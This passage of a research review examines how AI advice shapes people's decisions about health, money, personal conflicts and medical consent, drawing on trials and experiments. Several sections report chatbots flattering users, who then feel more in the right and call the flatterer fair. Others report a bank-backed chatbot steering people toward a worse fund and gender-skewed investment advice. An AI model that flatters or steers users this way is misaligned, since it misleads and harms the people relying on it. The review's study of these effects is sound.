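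An AI's good track record also doesn't show what matters most to Frank. If he accepts "you should have the operation" without thinking about that, he has skipped the part of the decision that only he could do. Accepting an answer without thinking it through can be sensible when the question is factual but a failure when the decision depends on the person's preferences. "Cognitive surrender" is therefore best treated as a description of how someone reached an answer, without implying that they were wrong to reach it that way.

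Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about where AI fits into thinking. Shaw and Nave call it "System 3", a third source of answers beside fast intuition and slow deliberation. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) accept that this captures something important but think the theory faces significant challenges. They defend a rival account, System 0, in which AI shapes thinking before intuition and deliberation begin. The puzzle experiments fit Shaw and Nave's account well, since people either took the AI's answer or worked out their own. System 0 seems to better describe the woman with the one-sided list of reasons, who does all the deliberating herself.

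### Judging how sure to be

AI advice often raises people's confidence more than their accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, and people without it at 65. Those with the AI also solved slightly more puzzles, which justified part of the increase, but their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were about as confident when the AI had been wrong as when it had been right.

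The gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger on the film questions. In the second experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people without AI or payment rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the answers right, so their average confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with the AI rated their confidence at 76 and got 10% right. Payment barely reduced this gap, since confidence with the AI was still about 74 when a wrong answer cost money. The researchers had chosen the questions to make the AI fail, so the gap would be far smaller in ordinary use.

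AI advice can also make people less sure. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment with 440 people whose judgement conflicted with advice presented as coming from an AI. Their confidence fell, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice. This probably doesn't contradict the other results, because the advice here challenged a view people already held, whereas in the puzzle and trivia experiments many could ask the AI before settling on an answer. Those who rejected the advice seem to have been left with some doubt, which could be healthy or harmful depending on whether they or the AI were right.

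Flattery affects how sure people are of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had 1,605 people imagine themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical AI over eight rounds of live chat.

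In the two experiments with imagined dilemmas, people who got the flattering reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more "in the right" than people who got the critical one, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends, differences of about one point and half a point on the seven-point scales. In the messages they wrote to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice.

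These are among the few results here that involve people's own lives, but the researchers measured what participants intended to do, not whether they later apologised. The experiments had no group with neutral advice or no advice, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves rather than from flattery. When the conflict was real, nobody could check who had been in the right, so the critical AI may have persuaded some participants to plan an apology they didn't owe.

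Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the same adviser. Many described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair". Mistaking a flatterer for a neutral judge could make their other mistakes worse, because it gives people more reason to be sure of themselves than if they knew they were talking to a supporter.

### Knowing what moved one

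People who know what swayed them can reconsider whether it should have. In the stock-ranking experiment, Rahman and colleagues found that people who got tailored arguments felt more influenced than other participants did, but did not rate the AI as clearly more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. Someone who judged the AI's influence by their opinion of it would have missed this difference.

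The people who began furthest from the AI's ranking moved furthest towards it, even though they thought its advice less correct. But they also had the most room to move, since someone who already agreed with the AI could not have moved towards it.

Disliking AI gives people little protection from its influence. Kappes and colleagues (2026), at City St George's, University of London, ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. According to pressetext's *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt*, a German-language news report, a negative attitude to AI did not reduce its influence on people's decisions. The report describes their dependence on AI as conscious, so some of the sceptics may have known they were using the advice. They may still have wrongly assumed that their scepticism made them harder to sway.

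Earlier work from the same university had similar results. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso (2024) gave 716 people investment tasks with advice from an AI or a person. Participants used both kinds of advice to a similar extent, even if they preferred human advice. However, those with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they favoured.

People also fail to predict how they will respond to AI advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found, in three experiments with 1,176 participants, that people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. The researchers think people were unsure what AI could do until they saw its recommendations. Someone who sincerely says they would never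 take financial advice from a chatbot may still follow that advice after seeing it.

Knowing that an adviser is an AI, or that it has an interest in the choice, doesn't always reduce its influence. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery changed their judgements just as much. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) reports that 64% chose the better fund without advice, compared with about 87% when a chatbot promoted it and about 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

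The participants knew the chatbot had something to sell, which would lead a sensible investor to discount its advice. They apparently didn't take this into account, perhaps because its arguments seemed convincing on their own. They were also making an unfamiliar choice between imaginary funds, and people investing their savings might be warier.

People can overestimate an AI's influence as well. Participants in the donation experiment found LLM advisers more convincing than human ones, but their average donations were no different. Asking a patient whether a chatbot swayed her is therefore a weak test. She may say no because she dislikes AI, or yes because the conversation impressed her, and neither answer would show what she would have chosen without the chatbot.

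## Do chatbots help people decide about their own health, money and personal lives?

Chatbots have helped some people manage their money better. In a large trial about symptoms, though, people using a chatbot did no better than people using a search engine or their own knowledge. In another trial, people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot ended up no happier than people who discussed their hobbies with it.

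### Deciding what to do about symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine falling ill at home. Each person got one or two of ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions.

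The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the LLMs were given the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than people with LLMs, which implies that the control group succeeded in somewhat under half of cases. People with LLMs chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

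The LLMs were much less accurate at judging what level of care was needed, which is more pressing for someone who is ill. On their own they were right only 56.3% of the time, so a person who always followed their advice would still have made many mistakes. The main puzzle is why people did so badly at naming conditions that the LLMs could almost always name.

### Where the information got lost

| LLM | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care alone |
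|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Part of the problem was that people often gave the LLMs incomplete information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out necessary facts. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. In a clinic, the doctor asks about these facts, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

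The LLMs also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which weren't central to the scenario. In two conversations, an LLM first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the person supplied more detail. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to get emergency care.

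Even so, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly twice as often as people included one in their final answers. The loss was therefore larger after the LLM had mentioned a relevant condition (at least 34 percentage points) than before (about 26 points). The scoring probably exaggerates the later loss a little, because one relevant condition was enough for credit and people listed fewer conditions than the LLMs did.

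People also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. On average, the LLMs mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and people listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. That is only slightly better than picking from the LLM's suggestions at random. One person explained a choice by saying the AI had "seemed pretty confident". But some people steered the conversation away from an LLM's mistakes, and one seems to have held back a symptom to test its suggestions.

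Standard tests of medical AI would not have predicted these results. In several cases, an LLM scored more than 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLMs playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did best on different scenarios from real people.

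The trial also has limits. Its participants were not ill and were paid £2.25, so they lacked a real patient's fear and reasons to keep asking questions.

### Newer models

The trial's conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when it was published in February 2026. Current models have more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether this will help real users or just widen the gap between the knowledge a model has and what people get from it.

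A newer model could get some of the missing information by asking the questions a doctor would ask. Much of the argument about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, is about whether it does this. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that its advice wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. OpenAI replied that the study looked at single responses, whereas people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context (Advisory Board, 2026).

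Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) made the similar objection that the original test had forced the chatbot to answer A, B, C or D and had stopped it from asking for more information. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, once in the exam format and once as messages like those a patient might write. The models did better with the patient-style messages.

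That is a good reason to distrust the 51.6% figure as an estimate of how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use. But it doesn't show that people would do better with the newer models, because no patients took part, and Bean and colleagues' simulated patients had also done much better than real people. The advice still depends on how someone describes the problem. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, the chatbot tended to give less urgent advice to users who played down their symptoms, or who mentioned friends or relatives who did. A man who says his chest pain is probably nothing may therefore get less urgent advice than he needs.

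It may be harder to stop people from picking the wrong suggestion. A chatbot could offer one firm recommendation instead of two or three possibilities, and more people would presumably accept its answer. If it was usually right, they would do better on average, but they would be no better at noticing when it was wrong.

### Trusting a wrong medical answer

People without medical training seem poor at noticing this. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an MIT Media Lab experiment in which 300 non-experts evaluated answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers on an online healthcare platform. An LLM had written the others, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy.

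Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from AI. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They also reported a strong tendency to follow the potentially harmful advice in the inaccurate answers and to seek medical attention they didn't need.

This is weaker evidence about behaviour than Bean and colleagues' trial, because participants said what they would do about a written answer and had no illness of their own. Doctors' answers on a website may also be easy to match. The higher ratings for accurate AI answers suggest that participants noticed some difference in quality, but not enough to be wary of the inaccurate ones.

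Together, the two studies suggest that simply telling people to trust chatbots either more or less wouldn't help much. People in Bean and colleagues' trial left out correct suggestions, while Shekar and colleagues' participants were willing to act on wrong answers. Both groups had trouble telling good advice from bad, a problem Guo and colleagues measure as discrimination loss.

### Advice about personal problems

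People often report acting on a chatbot's advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 people from a representative UK sample. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

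The control figure is surprisingly high for a conversation about hobbies. The chatbot had no instructions to advise this group, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per message exchanged. If someone who likes baking tries a sourdough recipe the chatbot suggested, that counts as following advice. Because a "yes" to this question can mean something that minor, the headline figure of three in four people is less dramatic than it sounds.

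The difference of 16 percentage points doesn't measure how much the AI changed people's behaviour either, because the two groups got advice about different things. A woman who already planned to see her doctor can truthfully say she followed the chatbot's advice to do so. If half the people who followed the advice would have done the same anyway, the conversation changed the behaviour of about 38% of the group. To find the real proportion, researchers would need to ask people before the chat what they planned to do, and include a group that thought about a personal problem without AI.

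The answers are also self-reported, so some people may have forgotten what the chatbot suggested, or said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. If inaccurate yes answers were equally common in both groups, they would raise both percentages and leave the difference about right. But people may feel more pressure to report progress on a health problem than on a hobby.

Luettgau and colleagues were concerned that people didn't become more cautious when more was at stake. They had an LLM rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each conversation's advice was. More than 60% of people said they had followed advice rated "high" or "very high". People who described their problem as very severe were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still did.

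Following a chatbot's advice when the stakes are high could mean that people rely on AI without thinking about the consequences, or that the advice was good. For example, someone whom a chatbot tells to get a worrying lump examined should go. In the trial, a fine-tuned LLM checked every message for harmful advice before participants saw it, and the researchers estimated that only 0.09% of the messages were potentially harmful. Participants therefore had little bad advice to reject, so we can't tell from the trial whether they would have rejected it. The researchers had also told all participants to treat the advice with caution.

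Giving the chatbot personal information, such as a participant's age and answers to earlier questions, raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect is small, but a chatbot with months of someone's conversations would have far more personal information. People were also more likely to follow advice when they found it surprising or when the chatbot flattered them more during the conversation, though the researchers didn't randomize either factor.

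The advice produced no lasting gain in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. This may be because people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

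These results don't show that the advice was useless, because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot and there was no comparison group without one. Well-being after three weeks is also a poor measure of how good a decision was, since someone who ends an unhappy relationship after careful thought may well feel worse for a while.

### Saving and investing

Financial advice is easier to evaluate, because economists have theories of how people should manage money over a lifetime. Economists broadly recommend saving during working years, spreading investments widely, and taking less risk with age. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) tested how far LLMs would move people towards this pattern. They asked 1,000 adults to describe their finances and then write one request for advice about spending and another about investing. The requests averaged 27 words each.

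The researchers simulated people's lives from their early twenties to about 90, with realistic wages, taxes, investment returns and job losses. At each stage, a simulated person sent one of the real requests to an LLM such as GPT-5.2 and did what it recommended.

The advice was better than the researchers had expected. Compared with real people, simulated people who followed it saved more, put more money in diversified stock funds, and held less in stocks after age 45. Nearly all of those over 30 built up substantial savings. The LLMs also raised important matters that people hadn't asked about. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that 83% of the answers covered liquidity (how easily someone can get at their money), although only 6% of people had mentioned it. Most people can't afford to ask a human adviser such questions regularly, and human advisers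 have their own biases and conflicts of interest.

The LLMs did worse when circumstances changed. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that they told people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even those with savings. They also tended to let investments drift away from the intended mix. More detailed instructions, of the kind a finance professor might write, improved the advice about spending and saving but still led to too little rebalancing.

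The people who most needed help also got somewhat worse advice. Requests from people with low financial literacy led to about 4% less simulated wealth at age 60 than requests from people with high literacy. Requests from people who had never asked AI about money led to about 6% less than requests from those who had. Women's requests led to about 4% less than men's. Two-thirds of this gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from the LLM recommending fewer stocks when the same request was identified as coming from a woman.

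Advice that leads to less wealth can still be good advice. Stocks have higher expected returns but carry more risk, and a woman who wants safer savings may be glad to hold fewer of them. But adding "I am a woman" to a request doesn't express that preference. If the LLM assumes it, the response should state the assumption and let her correct it.

The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice for their whole lives, which nobody has yet been able to do. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) provides evidence on real investors. A US wealth-management platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, and Baldinger linked customers' conversations with it to their trades. Customers began using the assistant at different times, so she could compare changes in users' investments with changes among customers who hadn't started.

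Using the assistant increased investment in index funds, which hold many companies at once, by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. It also reduced the expected return that people lost, at a given level of risk, by diversifying too little. This reduction averaged 0.43 percentage points, and it was 1.01 points for people with the least diversified portfolios, who had the most to gain. But customers chose when to start using the assistant, and some may have started because they had just decided to reorganize their investments. In that case, the assistant caused only part of the improvement.

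The benefit also seems to depend on the question. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several LLMs for stock recommendations every day. The recommended portfolios were undiversified, favoured large companies that had been in the news, and didn't clearly beat the market after adjustment for the kinds of stocks they held. So a chatbot may suggest index funds to someone who asks where to put their savings, but it gives a list of famous companies to someone who asks which stocks to buy, who probably needs the advice about index funds more.

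Chatbots can help with paperwork too. In a field experiment in Dallas County, Texas, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, found that access to a chatbot raised the share of households appealing their property tax from 41.4% to 50.5%, nearly twice the effect of an earlier guide sent by post. The gain was smaller for less-educated households and those with cheaper homes. In shopping, people's interests can differ from the seller's. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, found that people spent more with a chatbot's recommendations than with ordinary search.

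### Acting differently without understanding more

In an experiment on inflation, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026, *What Would Jeeves Do?*) measured both what people did after talking to an AI and what they understood. Someone who expects prices to rise quickly might have reason to buy a car now or move savings out of a bank account, but households act on such expectations much less than standard economic models predict. The researchers suspected that many people don't know how to act on their expectations.

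In July 2026, the researchers surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third did both, and the control group did neither. The inflation figure was meant to change people's expectations, while the conversation was meant to change the advice they had. Comparing the four groups let the researchers see whether the same change in expectations led to different spending when people also had advice.

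People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The conversation changed how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending. However, they remained about as uncertain as before, explained inflation in much the same way, and understood economic concepts no better.

It would be unfair to blame the AI for all of this. Five minutes is a short time to learn much, and a person who asks how to spend less on groceries hasn't asked for an economics lesson. They may now understand their own budget better, which matters more to the decision than a definition of inflation. People did learn something from a purpose-built chatbot in a study by So, Lo and Ross. Choukhmane suggests that people start by using AI to build their financial understanding instead of simply following its advice.

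People benefit from understanding the reasons for advice even when the advice they get is right. Suppose a chatbot tells a couple to put off replacing their car because prices are rising faster than their wages. If they remember only the recommendation and not the reason, they may not realize that a raise might change it.

For some decisions, not understanding the advice does little harm. Almost any investor would prefer a higher expected return at the same risk, so a person can do well by buying an index fund on a chatbot's advice without being able to explain why diversification works. The chatbot also needs little information about the person, which may be why such short requests produced good advice.

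Frank's decision about his knee is different because the best option depends on something he may not think to mention. Suppose he tells a chatbot about his pain, his age and his scans, and asks whether a replacement is worth having. He leaves out his wife's illness because it isn't about his knee. Even with complete information about knee surgery, the chatbot could give him an answer that doesn't fit his situation.

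A better chatbot might ask whether anyone at home depends on him, then explain how long he would be unable to help her out of bed, so that he could think about who else might do it. Just telling him to wait until spring might be equally good advice, but if his sister then offered to move in for January, he might not realise that he could have the operation sooner.

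## Does AI help patients understand what they consent to?

AI can make consent forms easier to read, and patients who talk to a chatbot before they see a doctor feel about as well informed as patients who only see the doctor. It is less clear whether AI helps patients understand more, because few studies have tested them on the facts.

Many patients do not understand the procedures they agree to through the ordinary consent process. *Assessment of the Factors Influencing the Patient's Comprehension of the Informed Consent* reports on 201 patients having procedures for pain. Of these, 192 were very satisfied with the consent process and said they had received adequate information, but the researchers could verify understanding of the procedure in only 58 of them (30%). *Animation-supported consent for urgent angiography and angioplasty* describes 100 patients who needed an urgent procedure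 to examine and widen the arteries of the heart. Only 38 reported understanding the procedure, 25 its benefits and 7 its risks.

*Large Language Model−Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures* (Decker, Trang and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which patients immediately forgot 40 to 80% of what clinicians told them, and almost half of what they remembered was wrong. A written consent form ought to help, since patients can reread it at home. US guidance recommends writing forms at a sixth-grade level, for readers aged about 11 or 12, but *Readability of Informed Consent Forms for Medical and Surgical Clinical Procedures*, a systematic review, found that most are difficult for a large share of patients to read. Forms for medical research are no better. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel,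 Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) describes them as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade level.

Better explanations can greatly improve patients' understanding without AI, so a chatbot that explains a procedure better than a hurried surgeon may still do no better than a good video. After nine hospitals began showing heart patients a short animation, 81 of the next 100 patients reported understanding the procedure, 73 its benefits and 61 its risks. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved comprehension. All three methods in which clinicians tested patients or asked them to explain the procedure in their own words (teach-back) also improved comprehension.

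### Rewriting consent forms

Researchers usually judge a rewritten form by its reading grade, the number of years of US schooling someone would need to understand it. A common formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "After the operation, a blood clot may form in your leg" has 11 words and 15 syllables, so its grade is 4.3 + 16.1 − 15.6, or about 4.8. Changing "may" to "can't" makes the sentence dangerously false but leaves its grade at 4.8. Deleting a risk can even improve a form's score. A low grade therefore shows that a form has short words and sentences, but not that it is accurate or complete, or that anyone has understood it.

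LLMs can greatly lower the reading grade of consent forms. In *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*, Ali, Connolly and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simplify forms from 15 US academic medical centres. According to Koliou and colleagues, the median reading grade fell from 13.9, which is university level, to 8.9.

The evidence that AI makes consent documents easier to read is less consistent than it first appears. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, five of which compared the Flesch-Kincaid grades of existing documents and AI versions. It reports that the AI text was easier to read in four of the five. But it swaps the two figures from *Artificial Intelligence as a Consent Aid for Carpal Tunnel Release* (Brock, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), which found that ChatGPT's text was harder to read than the standard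 leaflet on that hand operation. The table shows the corrected figures.

| Existing document | Its grade | Grade of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Carpal tunnel leaflet | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| Leaflets on pain medicines | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| Orthopaedic patient information | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| Plastic surgery documents | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| Surgeons' consent notes | 15.3 | 11.7 |

AI made the text easier to read in three cases and harder in two. In those two, professionals had already written a leaflet at about an eighth-grade level. AI seems to help most when the existing document is hard to read, as many are.

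Asking a chatbot for simpler language can also make its answers easier to read, but they may still be harder than requested. In a study by Shah and colleagues that the review describes, ChatGPT's answers about urology fell from a grade 12.2 reading level to 7.5 when the researchers asked for simpler answers, with little loss of quality. Decker and colleagues asked an older version, GPT-3.5, to explain six common operations at a sixth-grade level. Its explanations averaged grade 12.9 across four reading formulas, compared with 15.7 for notes by surgeons at the same hospital system, and no text from either source was simple enough to meet the sixth-grade level.

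Decker and colleagues also had surgeons rate each text from 0 to 3 for accuracy and completeness, without knowing who had written it. The chatbot and the surgeons both scored 1.7 on risks, but the chatbot scored higher on benefits (2.3 against 1.4) and on alternatives to surgery (2.7 against 1.4). Three of the surgeons' 30 notes and none of the chatbot's six contained inaccuracies. The gap on alternatives matters because patients can't choose an option they haven't heard of. However, some surgeons recorded only that they had discussed the risks, benefits and alternatives, so their patients may have heard more than the notes show.

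Simplifying a consent form can also weaken its description of risks. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rewrite liver surgery consent forms from seven South Korean hospitals for a seventh-grader while keeping all essential information. The average sentence shrank from 15 words to 9, and the share of difficult words fell from 77% to 49%. Seven liver surgery specialists then rated the old and new forms on a similar scale, without being told which was which. Their average rating fell from 2.29 to 1.92 for the risk descriptions and from 2.21 to 1.71 for overall impression. Neither decline was statistically significant in a simple before-and-after comparison, but both were after the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals and between reviewers.

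The specialists thought the new forms were oversimplified and less professional, but did not point to anything missing. Their criticism might only mean that the forms no longer read as if a surgeon had written them. But when Oh and colleagues reread the form whose risk rating had fallen most, they found that GPT-4o had kept the list of complications and dropped details about how severe some of them could be, what they could lead to and how doctors would treat them. A patient who reads only that liver failure is possible knows less about what they are accepting than one who also reads how serious it can be.

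At one hospital, however, where the original form had been rated poorly, the AI version scored higher on risks, benefits, alternatives and overall impression. No patients took part, so the study does not show whether they would learn more from a shorter form that they finish or a fuller one that they give up on.

An AI version of a document can also have a different tone. In Gondode and colleagues' study of pain medicines, ChatGPT's leaflets were more positive in tone than the traditional ones, which were more serious. A cheerful leaflet might make a drug more appealing even if every fact in it is the same.

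### Answering questions before a procedure

Patients can question a chatbot for as long as they like without feeling they are wasting a surgeon's time. Eighteen of the 33 studies in the review by Dababneh and colleagues examined chatbots' answers to patients' questions, and experts mostly found the answers accurate. But in a study by Stroop and colleagues, surgeons who assessed ChatGPT's answers to 139 questions about spinal surgery judged 31% too general and found serious medical errors in 1.3%.

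Patients can find AI answers clear even when readability formulas rate them as difficult. Trapp and colleagues showed cancer patients GPT-4's answers about radiotherapy, and 94% found them easy to understand. The answers scored 24 out of 100 for reading ease, a level usually considered suitable for university graduates. The formula may overestimate the difficulty for patients who already know the vocabulary of their illness, or fluent writing may have made patients feel they understood more than they did. The researchers could have tested this by asking patients to explain an answer in their own words.

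Chatbots rarely check what patients understand. Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, told four chatbots that a patient had cancer and asked for everything the patient needed to know to consent to an operation. In July 2025, they collected 24 answers covering six operations. Only one included any attempt to check what the patient understood, in the form of an offer to help with a pathology report. The answers also contained mistakes, including a reference to a "rectal feeding tube" after an operation to remove the gullet. A newer chatbot might well avoid that error. The missing check may be simpler to fix, since a hospital could instruct a chatbot to ask patients what they have understood.

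Three trials gave real patients a chatbot around the time of an appointment. The smallest, *Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice* (Chung, Sidhom and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 18 men to either the usual consultation or the same consultation plus ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the ChatGPT group's understanding at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the other group, and the ChatGPT group's consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6.

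The trial measured the clinician's impression of how well each man understood. A man who asks few questions because ChatGPT has already answered them may seem well informed even if the answers were wrong. With nine men in each group, one or two unusual patients could also have produced much of the difference. The paper describes the trial as randomized, but its registry entry, as shown in Veeva's *Utility of ChatGPT in pre vasectomy counselling in an office based setting*, lists it as non-randomized with 40 planned participants.

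A larger trial found no benefit. Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, randomly assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or similar problems to use GPT-4o before their first visit, after it or not at all. Patients' uncertainty about their options (decisional conflict) did not differ between the groups immediately or three months later. Surveys also showed no difference in how well patients understood their diagnosis. Decisional conflict was low in every group, so a chatbot had little room to reduce it. But patients assigned to use GPT-4o were more likely to be using a chatbot at home three months later, so a single session in a clinic may start a habit.

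### The PEAR trial

An anaesthesia trial comes closest to moving the explanation from the doctor to a chatbot. In *Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact*, Ke (2026) randomly assigned 130 adults awaiting surgery to two groups. One group used PEAR, a multilingual chatbot that bases its answers on the hospital's own consent materials, before the standard consultation. The other group had only the consultation. Afterwards, patients rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the risks, how confident they were in the anaesthesia plan, and how well they could recall and explain the main risks.

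The researchers wanted to show that the groups were about equal. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, because that can happen just because a trial is small. They decided in advance that a gap of up to half a point would be too small to matter, so the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between groups had to lie within half a point of zero. All three ratings met this requirement. For understanding of the risks, the PEAR group scored 0.03 points lower, with an interval from 0.19 lower to 0.13 higher.

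Both groups had seen a clinician by then, so this result doesn't show what PEAR achieved by itself. Patients who had used PEAR but not yet met the clinician gave ratings similar to those the other group gave after the consultation, which is a better indication of PEAR's own effect. However, the trial found only that these ratings did not differ significantly, which is weaker evidence than passing the half-point test.

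All of these scores were self-rated, so they don't show whether patients could explain the risks as well as they said they could. Nearly all the pain patients described earlier were satisfied with what they had been told, but fewer than a third had a verifiable understanding. If the standard consultation also leaves patients feeling better informed than they are, PEAR may have done the same.

PEAR's clearest benefit was to the hospital, where it reduced the time spent on consultation and documentation by 19.3 minutes per patient. Clinicians found inaccuracies in the documentation in 16.9% of encounters and rated all of them minor or moderate. Patients weren't necessarily told the same wrong information, but someone still has to read the notes closely enough to catch the errors, which takes up some of the time saved.

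### Conducting the consent conversation

Only one of the chatbot trials clearly tested what patients knew. Aydin, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of artificial intelligence-assisted informed consent obtained before coronary angiography*, studied people about to have their first angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. They randomly assigned patients to the usual consent process or to one that used ChatGPT, then gave them a questionnaire about the risks. The ChatGPT group gave significantly more correct answers (p < 0.001), and the two groups were equally satisfied.

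This is the best evidence that a chatbot can improve understanding, and it came from a model that is now very old. The small p-value means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how large the difference was. A patient could also answer more questions about risks correctly and still not know the alternatives. Satisfaction didn't change, so a hospital that surveyed only satisfaction would have missed the improvement.

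*ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more cautious way of using AI with patients having the operation that Frank is considering. The surgeon explained why the patient needed a new knee, as usual. When the patient asked a question, the surgeon shortened it to 20 words or fewer, an assistant typed it into GPT-4, and the surgeon checked the answer and put it in context. The researchers randomly assigned 60 patients to this process or to an ordinary conversation, and 55 completed the study.

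After giving consent, patients in the ChatGPT group had lower anxiety scores (10.5 against 12.8 on a standard hospital questionnaire). They were also more satisfied with what they had been taught before the operation (4.2 against 3.4 out of 5). Gan and colleagues did not test patients' understanding; the question they describe as assessing comprehension had answers ranging from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

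Reducing a patient's anxiety is worthwhile in itself and may help them take in what the surgeon says. But a patient might be calm without having understood that the new joint could become infected. The study's design also can't rule out that patients felt calmer because they saw the surgeon take each question seriously enough to look it up.

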